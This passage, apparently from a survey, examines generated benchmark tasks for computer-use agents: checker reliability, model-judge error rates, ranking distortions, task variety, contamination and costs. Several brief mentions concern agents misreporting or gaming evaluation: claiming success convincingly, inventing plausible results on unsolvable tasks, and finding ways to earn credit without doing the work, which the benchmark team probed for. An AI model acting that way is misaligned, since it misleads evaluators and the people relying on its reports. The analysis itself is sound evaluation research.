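*Veritas* gives three reasons why coding agents find it difficult to write checkers. The agent sees the environment before anyone has attempted the task, but the checker has to work on what an attempt leaves behind. Some requirements are not in the instruction, such as a company's rule that an employee must confirm a refund with the customer before issuing it. The agent also has no real attempts to test the checker on.

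The software around the model also makes a large difference. *Veritas* measures agreement with official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Seven coding agents using the same model scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on a set of customer-service tasks. Adding instructions about the available evidence, a library of unstated rules and advice on writing checkers raised one agent's score from 0.56 to 0.79. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same additions raised that agent's score from 0.34 to 0.47 and the score of another agent, Claude Code, from 0.24 to 0.59.

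*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on desktop software. Its coding agent first writes inspection functions for each application and tests them on the running program. The task generator can then reuse these functions, much as OSWorld reused its shared library. The benchmark has 1,000 generated tasks across 33 applications.

To find faulty checkers, the team ran an agent on 450 simpler tasks and compared each checker's verdict with a language model's. The two verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the checker was wrong in 76 of these. The system repaired 68 of the 76. On a separate set of 120 attempts, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. This method can't find errors that the checker and the model share.

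The final checkers matched people's verdicts on 113 of the 120 attempts, while a model judge matched them on 95. Many mistakes are hard to see in a screenshot, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. But the team had to leave out 17 generated tasks that code could not fully check, including some that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. Generated checkers therefore restrict the choice of tasks, as hand-written ones do.

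Some papers on task generators report only how many of the checkers run. In *SCALECUA* (2026), 94.5% of the checkers ran after several rounds of automatic review and repair. Running is a minimum requirement, since a checker can run without errors and still grade a task incorrectly.

### How accurate are model judges?

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks, then tested 12 model judges against those labels. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each one passed had failed. In one case, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal and the agent only put it in the shopping basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

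The benchmarks' own checkers made the opposite error, passing only 55.9% of the successful attempts, although their precision was 83.8%. One checker rejected an answer that named the correct national park in a full sentence because it accepted only the park's name.

Xue and colleagues built a judge called WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. It lists the task's main requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. When it ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, its verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.7% of attempts by six agents.

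The judge was much less accurate in a later test by Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Using the same model as before, it agreed with annotators on only 64% of 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Different annotators and standards of success may explain part of the gap, but an agreement rate measured on some agents may not apply to another.

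Rosset and colleagues also compared WebJudge with an older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark and with their own Universal Verifier. Here a false pass rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passed, and a false fail rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejected:

| Judge | Model | False passes, 140 internal attempts | False fails, same set | False passes, 106 Online-Mind2Web attempts | False fails, same set |
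|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

A stronger model reduced false passes but increased false fails. The Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it sees the attempt, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It rarely passed a failed attempt, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones.

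Some of those rejections may have been right. When annotators read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed earlier, or they may have trusted a confident explanation too easily.

Other recent judges also vary in accuracy. *StructAgent* (2026) tested a judge similar to WebJudge on 150 labelled attempts and found 7 false passes and 14 false fails, or 86% agreement. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement on attempts by three agents at Online-Mind2Web tasks. Its judge receives the browser's requests as well as the screenshots, so it can check whether the agent applied a filter. It also used a newer model than the judges it was compared with, so we can't tell how much the requests helped. *CUAAudit* (2026) tested five models as judges on desktop tasks and found that accuracy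 fell in more complex environments and that even the better judges often disagreed with one another.

### Can a model recognise an impossible task?

Judges that are good at recognising success can still be poor at recognising impossible tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate desktop tasks and had people remove unclear ones. Annotators then labelled, for each subgoal in the recorded attempts, whether it was feasible and whether the agent had completed it.

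The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals. On a 100-point measure of agreement, it scored 94.3 and people scored 97.6. It was much worse than people at judging feasibility, scoring 61.9 compared with their 91.6. It labelled 5.1% of cases infeasible, while people labelled 15.3%.

More reasoning made the model more likely to call a subgoal feasible. With reasoning turned off, it labelled 9.7% of cases infeasible, closer to the human figure. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is partly subjective, since an option may seem missing until someone opens the right menu. They kept the infeasible subgoals to see how agents would respond. Benchmark designers who want to remove such subgoals cannot yet rely on the model to find them.

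### How errors change a ranking

Let $u$ be the share of unsolvable tasks, $p$ an agent's true success rate on the solvable ones, $a$ the judge's false pass rate and $b$ its false fail rate. The reported score is

$$s = (1-u)p(1-b) + \left[1-(1-u)p\right]a$$

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are unsolvable, and the judge rejects 10% of real successes. It passes 5% of agent A's failures but 15% of agent B's, perhaps because B claims success more convincingly:

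| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks completed | 600 of 950 (63.2%) | 560 of 950 (58.9%) |
| Successes that the judge recognises | 540 | 504 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 20 of 400 | 66 of 440 |
| Reported score | 56.0% | 57.0% |

Agent B ranks first although it completed 40 fewer tasks. If the judge had passed 5% of both agents' failures, B would have scored 52.6% and the ranking would have been correct. Equal error rates shrink the gap between two agents but don't reverse it, as long as $a + b$ is below 1.

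Unsolvable tasks can make the judge's error rate differ between A and B. B has 44 more false passes than it would at A's rate. All 44 could come from the 50 unsolvable tasks if B invents a plausible result where A reports that something is wrong. With a perfect judge, the unsolvable tasks would lower both scores by the same proportion and leave the order unchanged.

Lù and colleagues found that two automatic grading methods reversed experts' ranking of two agents on WebArena. Experts judged that an agent based on GPT-4o completed 42.3% of the tasks and one based on Qwen2.5-VL completed 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, and the benchmark's own checkers gave them 25.6% and 29.5%. Each agent was scored on only 78 tasks, but chance differences between tasks can't explain the reversal because all three methods scored the same attempts.

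### Does the generating model limit difficulty?

A generator that keeps only the tasks it has solved tends to discard the hardest ones. This is why the single-instruction method that Xie and colleagues tested produced few hard tasks.

The effect of such a filter depends on the generating model's ability. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) compared tasks before and after filtering, using the length of an example solution as a rough measure of difficulty. Filtering narrowed the range of difficulty for tasks generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but left it about the same for those generated by the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

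Making more attempts at each task allows a generator to keep harder tasks, but it also lets in more impossible ones. A task that a model completes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An impossible task has the same chance of appearing solved at least once if the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts.

Some generators avoid the limit by joining solved tasks or working backwards from a known answer. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) builds harder tasks by rewriting earlier ones over many rounds. From the seventh round on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved at most 15% of the tasks. By the fifteenth, it solved only 2.5%, even with four attempts at each. The paper attributes the drop to harder tasks, though repeated rewriting also creates more chances for errors.

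People can also show that a task is solvable when no model can complete it. In *OSWorld 2.0*, two people worked through every task, so the benchmark could include tasks that every agent failed.

### Do models favour their own family?

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence of this bias outside computer use. Models wrote the texts for a translation test and also judged the translations. Each model gained one advantage from writing the texts and another from judging, and together these were large enough for each model to rank itself first. Asking for varied texts did not remove the bias, because each model kept its own style, but texts that were measurably more diverse reduced it somewhat.

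*Silencer* (2025) also separates bias in writing a benchmark from bias in judging the answers. It traces the writing bias to several causes, so an impartial judge would not fully solve the problem. Some models also did worse on model-written benchmarks, whichever model wrote them.

These effects may be weaker in computer use. A checker that reads a spreadsheet is not biased toward one model's writing style. Xue and colleagues argue that WebJudge should have less of this bias because its input is mainly website screenshots rather than text written by a model.

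Their own results raise some doubt. People scored OpenAI's Operator 5 points above Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7, but WebJudge, running on OpenAI models, put the gap at 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 11.0 with o4-mini. This is only a hint that WebJudge favors OpenAI's agent, because the extra gap is about two standard errors and Operator's attempts may differ in other ways that affect a judge.

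Results from Lù and colleagues suggest the opposite. Averaged over three benchmarks, their GPT-4o judge overestimated the GPT-4o agent by about 4 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6 and Qwen2.5-VL by 11. GPT-5.1 also had no visible advantage on its own AgentSynth tasks, which suggests little bias. Nobody seems to have run a full test on computer tasks, with models from several families writing tasks for one another and people scoring every attempt.

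### The case for human authors

*OSWorld 2.0* rejected a language model's task proposals because they had unrealistic input files, unrelated operations and overlooked solutions. It treated generation as "an idea-generation aid rather than a replacement for human task design".

Realistic files matter because much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from information that the instruction leaves out. In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses by matching receipts in an email account with charges in a bank account and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. The task also contains a deliberate inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about. If a generator accidentally put the wrong date on a receipt, the agent could not tell whether the error was part of the test. Human annotators used or adapted real materials where they could, and made names, dates and amounts agree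 across all the sources.

Unrelated operations make a task longer without testing whether an agent can keep track of connected work. *OSWorld-Pro* encountered the same problem and discarded generated tasks with unconnected subgoals, such as opening a video and then an unrelated text document.

The third problem matches Yin and colleagues' finding that even the best models' checkers rejected many correct solutions. Human authors also miss alternative solutions, and the hand-written checkers in *AgentRewardBench* rejected 44% of successful attempts. But someone writing a task for *OSWorld 2.0* could watch two colleagues attempt it, ask why they had done something differently, and change the instruction or the checker.

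The *OSWorld 2.0* team did use models for other parts of the work, where people could review the results. Agents drafted the scoring tests, tried out the tasks, and looked for ways to earn credit without doing them. A model judge decides 11.53% of the total score, and never more than half of the score for any one task. Before using a judge's instructions, the team tested them on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar.

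The team spent more than a year on the benchmark, so its verdict may partly reflect outdated models. Stronger models could probably fix the unrelated operations most easily, because a program can already require each step to use an earlier result. They could also make the dates and amounts in a set of files agree. Reproducing the disorder of a real company's records would be harder, because companies rarely publish them and a stronger model wouldn't have any more access to them.

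Models are also getting better at writing checkers that accept other valid solutions. In Yin and colleagues' tests, checkers written by GPT-5.1 accepted 35.2% of correct solutions, while those written by GPT-6 Astra accepted 67.4%. Giving Astra more time to reason made almost no difference overall. Having several different agents attempt each task may work better, because their attempts can reveal solutions that no model predicted.

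Someone still has to decide whether an unexpected solution is acceptable. Rosset and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent has succeeded if it books a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy. Some users would only care about getting the table, while others might have a voucher for Resy. A stronger model could write a checker that accepts the OpenTable booking or one that rejects it, but it can't tell from the request alone which one the user would want.

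## What improves when tasks are generated, and what new limits appear?

Generated tasks are supposed to be more varied than hand-written ones, with new ones ready whenever old ones leak and no need to repair them one by one. Each of these gains is real but partial. Once tasks are easy to produce, the expense of running agents on them and the effort of building realistic environments matter more.

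### Measuring variety

One common measure is embedding distance. As GTA does with web pages, a model turns each instruction $i$ into a list of numbers $e_i$ that represents its meaning, here scaled to length 1. The average distance between the $n$ tasks in a set is then

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} e_i \cdot e_j$$

Another measure is the near-duplicate rate, the share of tasks whose closest neighbour is more similar than some threshold. This rate can be high even when the average distance between tasks is large. If a set contains 100 very different tasks and 49 slightly reworded copies of each, its average distance is almost the same as that of the 100 originals, but nearly all its tasks are near-duplicates.

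Both measures compare meanings, which can be a poor guide to what the agent has to do. Finding a hotel in Oslo and finding a lentil soup recipe involve unrelated subjects, but both may need only a search box and a click. Coverage measures instead count the parts of a website or the kinds of action that the tasks use. Huang and colleagues borrowed their coverage measure from software testing, where programmers measure what share of their code the tests run.

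On that measure, GTA did far better than three older sets. Two of them, AgentTrek (20%) and NNetNav (24%), were also generated automatically, but they covered only somewhat more than WebDS (11%), which people curated. Automatic generation therefore did little by itself to raise coverage. The comparison is rough, because the team measured each older set on a different site. Annotators rated the overall quality of GTA and WebDS almost equally, at 1.82 and 1.77 out of 3.

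Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that older benchmarks rarely or never test some interactions. They had Claude Opus 4.8 label the interactions in 15,700 mostly hand-written tasks from WebArena, WebShop, WebVoyager and Mind2Web. Only 0.3% of the 52,000 labels involved dragging, and none involved drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. This gap had hidden how much agents struggle with dragging. On MiniWeb, ten agents completed 12.4% of the dragging steps on average, compared with 38.0% for the next-hardest group of interactions. But no generator discovered the missing interactions. The researchers added them in brainstorming sessions, and their generator then made tasks for them.

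Chaining subtasks also adds variety by combining applications. More than 60% of the trajectories in *AgentSynth* use at least two applications, compared with 27% of tasks in the original OSWorld. People can match this rate when they set out to, as in *OSWorld 2.0*, where about 65% of tasks need two or more applications or services. But counting applications doesn't show whether a task's steps form a connected workflow or are unrelated.

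*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) compares generated and hand-written tests for customer-service agents. These agents must follow a company's written rules, so a demanding test includes many requests that break them. Model judges found 0.38 to 0.60 such violations per task in the 50 hand-written airline tasks of τ³-bench. Sets generated by small Llama models had about as few, and sets generated by stronger models had more. This measure favours the generator, which builds each task from a chosen combination of rules. The paper also measures the share of rules that at least three tasks break, but this favours the generated airline sets because they have 100 tasks each.

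### Why a model repeats itself

A language model that receives the same request thousands of times draws each answer from the same distribution, so its favourite ideas keep coming back. If $p_i$ is the chance of getting idea $i$, the expected number of different ideas after $N$ requests is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Suppose 100 common ideas account for 90% of a model's proposals, and 10,000 rare ones share the other 10%. After 5,000 requests, the model would have produced only about 590 different ideas. Huang and colleagues describe the same tendency to repeat common ideas in models that explore shopping websites. The models keep choosing product pages and overlook rewards programmes, sales and new arrivals.

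Adding a persona to the request shifts the distribution of generated tasks. AgentSynth takes its personas from a large public collection, and reviewers judged that 94% of a sample of its tasks suited the assigned persona. This shows that personas influence the tasks, but the result doesn't measure how many repeats they prevent, since a nurse and a lawyer might both get the task of adding up a column of expenses.

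Quotas and temperature offer more direct control. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) requested 60 tasks for each combination of seven subject areas and three difficulty levels, and had the first model draft them at a temperature of 2.0. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common in a model's output. If one word is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is only 10 times as likely at 2. The drafts are more varied but less coherent, so a second model revises at least 30–50% of each one at a temperature of 1.0. In a smaller test without this revision, 59.5% of tasks passed the final check, compared with 74.1% for the full system.

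A novelty filter, like the one Chen and colleagues use, removes repeats but can't supply new ideas. In the example above, a perfect filter would reduce 5,000 proposals to 590 distinct tasks. At $0.10 per proposal, each distinct task would cost about $0.85.

### Do generated tasks rank agents in the same order?

An odd set of generated tasks could still be useful if it ranked agents in the same order as a hand-written set. Nobody seems to have published a rank correlation between generated and hand-written tasks for computer-use agents, so the evidence is indirect.

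In AgentSynth, changing the model that generated the tasks had little effect on how the agents ranked. With four generators and six difficulty levels, an agent based on GPT-5.1 beat one based on GPT-4.1 in all 24 comparisons. This is encouraging, but a consistent ranking is easy to get when one agent is much stronger. The comparison also covered only generated task sets, not hand-written ones.

Results on generated tasks may not hold on human-written ones. In MiniWeb, there was a clear winner between the trained and untrained models on the short generated tasks, but they virtually tied on the longer human-written tasks. Koren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which synthetic test data changed the ranking of models.

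Even rewording the requests can change how agents rank. Li and colleagues kept 74 tasks and their checkers fixed while a model rewrote each request as an expert, an older person, a young person and a practical user with a deadline might phrase it. The average completion score of nine agents fell from 68.9% to 44.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second on the original requests but seventh on those phrased as an older person might.

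The published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.4 between agents' results on the original requests and their average results on the rewritten ones. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since five of the nine agents score within about two points of one another on the original requests. The rewritten requests also leave out some requirements and add others, as real users might. The comparison shows how much the wording matters, but not which wording ranks the agents correctly.

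### Fresh tasks from a familiar generator

Regenerating tasks before each test, as Huang and colleagues suggest for GTA, prevents agents from relying on memorised answers because the questions are newer than any model's training data. But a developer who has the generator can also make unlimited practice tasks. From these, the agent can learn which controls the generator uses most, how its instructions are worded and how long its tasks usually are, without seeing any test tasks. In the terms used earlier, this is tuning rather than contamination, and testing on a fresh batch from the same generator can't reveal it.

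Some of what an agent learns from generated tasks carries over to other benchmarks. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,856 recorded attempts at tasks on websites that their system had rebuilt. The model's score rose by 9.9 points on REAL and 13.3 points on WebArena-Verified, two benchmarks built by other teams. Developers can't tell from a generator's own tests whether an agent has gained broader skill or only become familiar with that generator's tasks, so they also need tasks from another source.

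Benchmark designers can also keep part of the generator out of training. Pham-Dinh and colleagues held out 13 of MiniWeb's 65 websites so that an agent couldn't succeed on them by remembering their layouts. The held-out sites still shared the training sites' list of interactions and style of instruction. Using a different generating model would change the style, but it might also change the difficulty.

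### Comparing scores from different versions

In AgentSynth, the agent based on GPT-4.1 averaged 17% across the six levels when GPT-4.1 wrote the tasks and 13% when GPT-5 did. With about 300 tasks in each set, the four-point gap could be due to chance. But if the two scores came from different years, readers might conclude that one agent was worse. Huang and colleagues warn that GTA's difficulty can likewise vary from one crawl to the next.

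School exams have a similar problem, and exam boards often handle it with anchor questions that appear in more than one year's paper. Suppose agent A took the old version of a benchmark and agent B took the new one. Let $s$ be an agent's score on the tasks that changed and $a$ its score on the shared anchor tasks. The estimated change in the benchmark's ease is

$$(s_B - s_A) - (a_B - a_A)$$

If agent A scored 60% on the old version and agent B scored 66% on the new one, but both scored 50% on the anchors, the tasks shared by both versions, then the new version is probably about six points easier and B is no better than A. This method needs many anchors. With 30 anchors and a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' results, the anchor difference has a standard error of about nine points. Reducing that to three points would take about 280 anchors. Anchors can also leak because they stay the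 same. An agent that has memorised them gets undeserved credit and makes the new version look harder than it is.

Rerunning the old agents on the new version avoids these assumptions but costs more. One run of all nine model configurations in the main results of *OSWorld 2.0* costs about $30,000 at the paper's prices. Some old models may no longer be available.

Fixed seeds only ensure that everyone who tests an agent on one release gets the same tasks. Templates make successive releases fairly similar, because the same kinds of task come back with new values. A language model may give different output even with the same seed, so a team that generates tasks with one has to save the tasks themselves. If the tasks use live websites, the team would also have to save the pages.

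### Which repairs are no longer necessary?

When tasks are regenerated, nobody has to fix expired dates, changed prices and deleted articles one task at a time. Crawling and describing about 2,000 pages for GTA takes 30 to 40 minutes on one machine. At $0.10 per task, replacing all 5,600 tasks every month would cost about $6,700 a year. Checking and repairing 6,000 tasks on live sites would take about 18,500 hours a year, according to the earlier estimate.

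However, the saving depends on nobody checking the new tasks. At GTA's error rate, each full batch would contain more than 700 wrong answers. Users of a fixed benchmark can find such errors over time and its makers can correct them permanently, but each regenerated batch replaces the old errors with new ones. Checking 5,600 answers a month at five minutes each would take about 470 hours, or three full-time jobs.

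Problems in the environment also remain. A crawler can't make tasks for a site that blocks it. An update to a phone app may change how the app stores messages, which would break the checker for every instance of a template. Generation helps here because one repair fixes all the instances. But the generator is another piece of software to maintain, with prompts, filters and a language model that its provider may withdraw.

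### What would 5,000 tasks cost to run?

*OSWorld 2.0* reports the average cost of one attempt at a task for each agent. The last column assumes the same price for a set of 5,000 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | 108 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $7,800 | $362,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | $3,600 | $168,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $2,800 | $128,000 |
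| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | $6.60 | $700 | $33,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $260 | $12,000 |

Writing a long task by hand still costs more at first than running an agent on it. A task that took 100 hours to make, well below the earlier rough figure of 240, would cost $2,500 in labour at $25 an hour, as much as 35 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. A task generated at AgentSynth's price of $0.60 costs less than a hundredth of one such attempt, so running the agent is the main expense from the start.

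Generated tasks are usually shorter and cheaper to run than *OSWorld 2.0*'s, but the price rises quickly when a generator makes them longer. An agent that rereads its whole history at every turn, with each turn adding $c$ tokens (the word fragments that models process), reads

$$c(1+2+\dots+k) = \frac{c\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens in $k$ turns. Twice as many turns would then require about four times as much reading. In *WebForge*, Gemini 3 Pro took 3.4 times as many turns on the hardest tasks as on the easiest ones, and read 7.8 times as many tokens. The actual growth was slower than the formula predicts but faster than the number of turns.

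Evaluators don't have to run every task, though. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) drew random subsets from several agent benchmarks 500 times. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the subset results had an average rank correlation of 0.932 with the full results and cost an estimated 82% less. With 30 tasks, the average correlation was 0.976.

A larger sample of tasks gives a more accurate estimate of an agent's score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) used a pool of about 520 tasks to track an agent as its developers changed it. Estimates from ten random tasks differed from the pass rate on the full pool by 10.5 points on average, compared with 6.2 points for the best selection method. With 200 tasks, the errors were 1.8 and 1.4 points, so careful selection helped much less.

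A team with 5,000 generated tasks could therefore run 200 at a time. At Claude Opus 4.8's price and score, each run of 200 would cost about $14,500 and have a standard error of just under three points. The other 4,800 tasks would add little to that measurement, but the team could release them in 24 more sets of 200 as earlier tasks leaked.

### Generating the websites as well

A generator that works on existing websites is limited by what those sites allow. For instance, an agent can't safely practise buying things on a real shop's site. Several systems now build the websites too, for far less than human programmers charge. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that each site takes about $1.93 and 20 minutes to build.

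Yuan, Yin and colleagues' system, WebForge, builds a small website for each task in four stages:

1. A planning model designs the task, its solution and its difficulty.
2. A coding model gathers real images and product data, then builds the pages.
3. A third model repairs faults and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays, which many self-hosted benchmarks lack.
4. A fourth follows the recorded solution in a browser. It rejects the task if the result is wrong or takes more than 50 steps.

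The site can also grade the agent's actions. It records what the agent has done, such as which items it put in a shopping basket, and computes a code from that record. Wrong actions can produce a code that looks valid but is incorrect. The agent reports the code it gets, so even a task that requires actions ends in a short answer that is easy to check.

Of 1,260 tasks, 934 passed the final stage. As with MiniWebGen, passing doesn't show that a task's instruction is clear. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 75.9% of the tasks. Since that model dates from 2025, current models may already be close to the maximum score.

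Rebuilding a specific real website is harder, because an outsider can see its pages but not the software and data behind them. Xie, Cai and colleagues use one model to explore a site, record what happens after each action and write a working copy. A separate verifier compares the copy with the recordings and reports any faults back to the model. The team has built 244 sites this way. The recorded cost averaged $2.63 per site across the 84 with usable records, though that figure omits some model calls and overheads.

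They compared five of their sites with copies of the same sites in WebHarbor, which people built with help from a coding agent:

| Measure | WebAnything | WebHarbor |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity to the original | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Judged closer to the original, out of 14 page states | 12 | 0, with 2 ties |
| Functions covered | 75% | 80% |
| Interaction tests passed | 63.3% | 76.7% |

The automatic copies looked more like the real sites but worked less often. The difference in working functions may be due to chance, since the last two percentages match 19 and 23 passes out of 30. On five other sites, the automatic copies passed 29 of 33 tests, while copies made by VeriEnv, the system in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), passed 21.

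The separate verifier was useful because it caught faults that the models that built the sites had missed. Those models passed their own work in 219 of 229 reports, but the verifier found faults in 39. It can check only what the explorer recorded, so if the explorer never tried a function on the original site, the copy may lack that function and the verifier would not detect the gap.

The sites support 12,984 tasks that agents completed and automatic evaluators accepted. This filter removes tasks that depend on broken functions, but it also removes tasks that were too hard for the agents. The remaining tasks therefore cover the parts of the copied sites that work, rather than everything people do on the originals.

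Building websites may soon be a minor expense. According to *AutoWebWorld* (2026), producing step-by-step reasoning for its demonstrations cost far more than generating its websites. Their content is harder to automate. *OSWorld 2.0* includes emails that arrive while the agent is working and a simulated user who can answer questions but knows only certain facts. Someone had to decide what each email would change and what the user would know, and make both consistent with the files on the computer.

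### Dividing the work between people and machines

Most of the newer projects mix human and machine work. For MiniWeb, a coding agent built the websites and people wrote the long tasks by hand. For *OSWorld 2.0*, people designed the tasks and used models mainly to test them. People do less in *StressWeb* (2026), where models build the websites from recorded tasks and people check that the instructions are clear and the workflows function.

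PersonaCUABench, from Li and colleagues, turned 74 borrowed tasks into 370 requests for each agent with little human work. These revealed a large weakness, but they all still depend on the same 74 goals, and some of the original checkers no longer fitted the requests.

Suppose a team wants 1,000 desktop tasks and already has the environment. Writing them all by hand at OSWorld's rate would take 4,900 hours. Writing 100 templates at ten hours each and making ten instances of each would take 1,000 hours. But if the correlation between instances of the same template is 0.5, those 1,000 tasks carry as much information as about 180 independent ones. That works out to 5.5 hours per independent task, slightly more than the 4.9 hours needed to write one by hand. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be 1.9 hours. Templates may therefore save little labour on a single test, and their main benefit can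 be supplying fresh versions later.

A third option is to have a model draft the tasks and two people each spend ten minutes trying every draft, as in the earlier estimate. If 72% of the drafts are solvable, as in Graph2Eval's web tasks, 1,000 usable tasks would take about 460 hours of human work with a model judge, or nearly 2,500 hours with hand-written checkers. The drafts may also resemble one another, as tasks made from the same template do.

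The mix of tasks that meets a team's needs with the least work depends on the purpose. A team that wants to test agents before each release may prefer to fill templates with new values. Finding unknown weaknesses requires more new kinds of task. For a public ranking of the best agents, the extra hours spent on reliable checkers are easier to justify, because small errors can reverse the order.

The following table compares the four approaches. It leaves out running costs, which depend mainly on the agent and the length of the tasks.

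| | Hand-written | Template-based | Model-proposed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Usually hours per task, and far more for long ones | Hours per template, almost nothing per instance | Often under $1 per task before human checks | From minutes to hours of human work per task |
| **Variety** | Limited by the authors' time and knowledge | Many instances of few kinds | Many subjects, but frequent repeats | Widest when people look for gaps and models fill them |
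| **Validity** | Best after independent attempts, though errors remain | High if the template is right, but one bug affects every instance | Often uncertain, especially with a model judge | Depends on whether people check tasks, checkers or both |
| **Contamination** | High risk once published | New values defeat memorised answers, but agents can learn the template | New tasks defeat memorised answers, but agents can learn the generator's habits | Lower if some sites or tasks stay private |
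| **Upkeep** | Repairs to individual tasks | Repairs to templates and apps | Little repair of old tasks, but new errors in each batch | Repairs to the environment and generator, plus checks of new tasks |
| **Comparability** | Good until someone changes the tasks | Good with fixed seeds, fair with new ones | Poor between batches without anchors or reruns | Good if a fixed core stays in every version |
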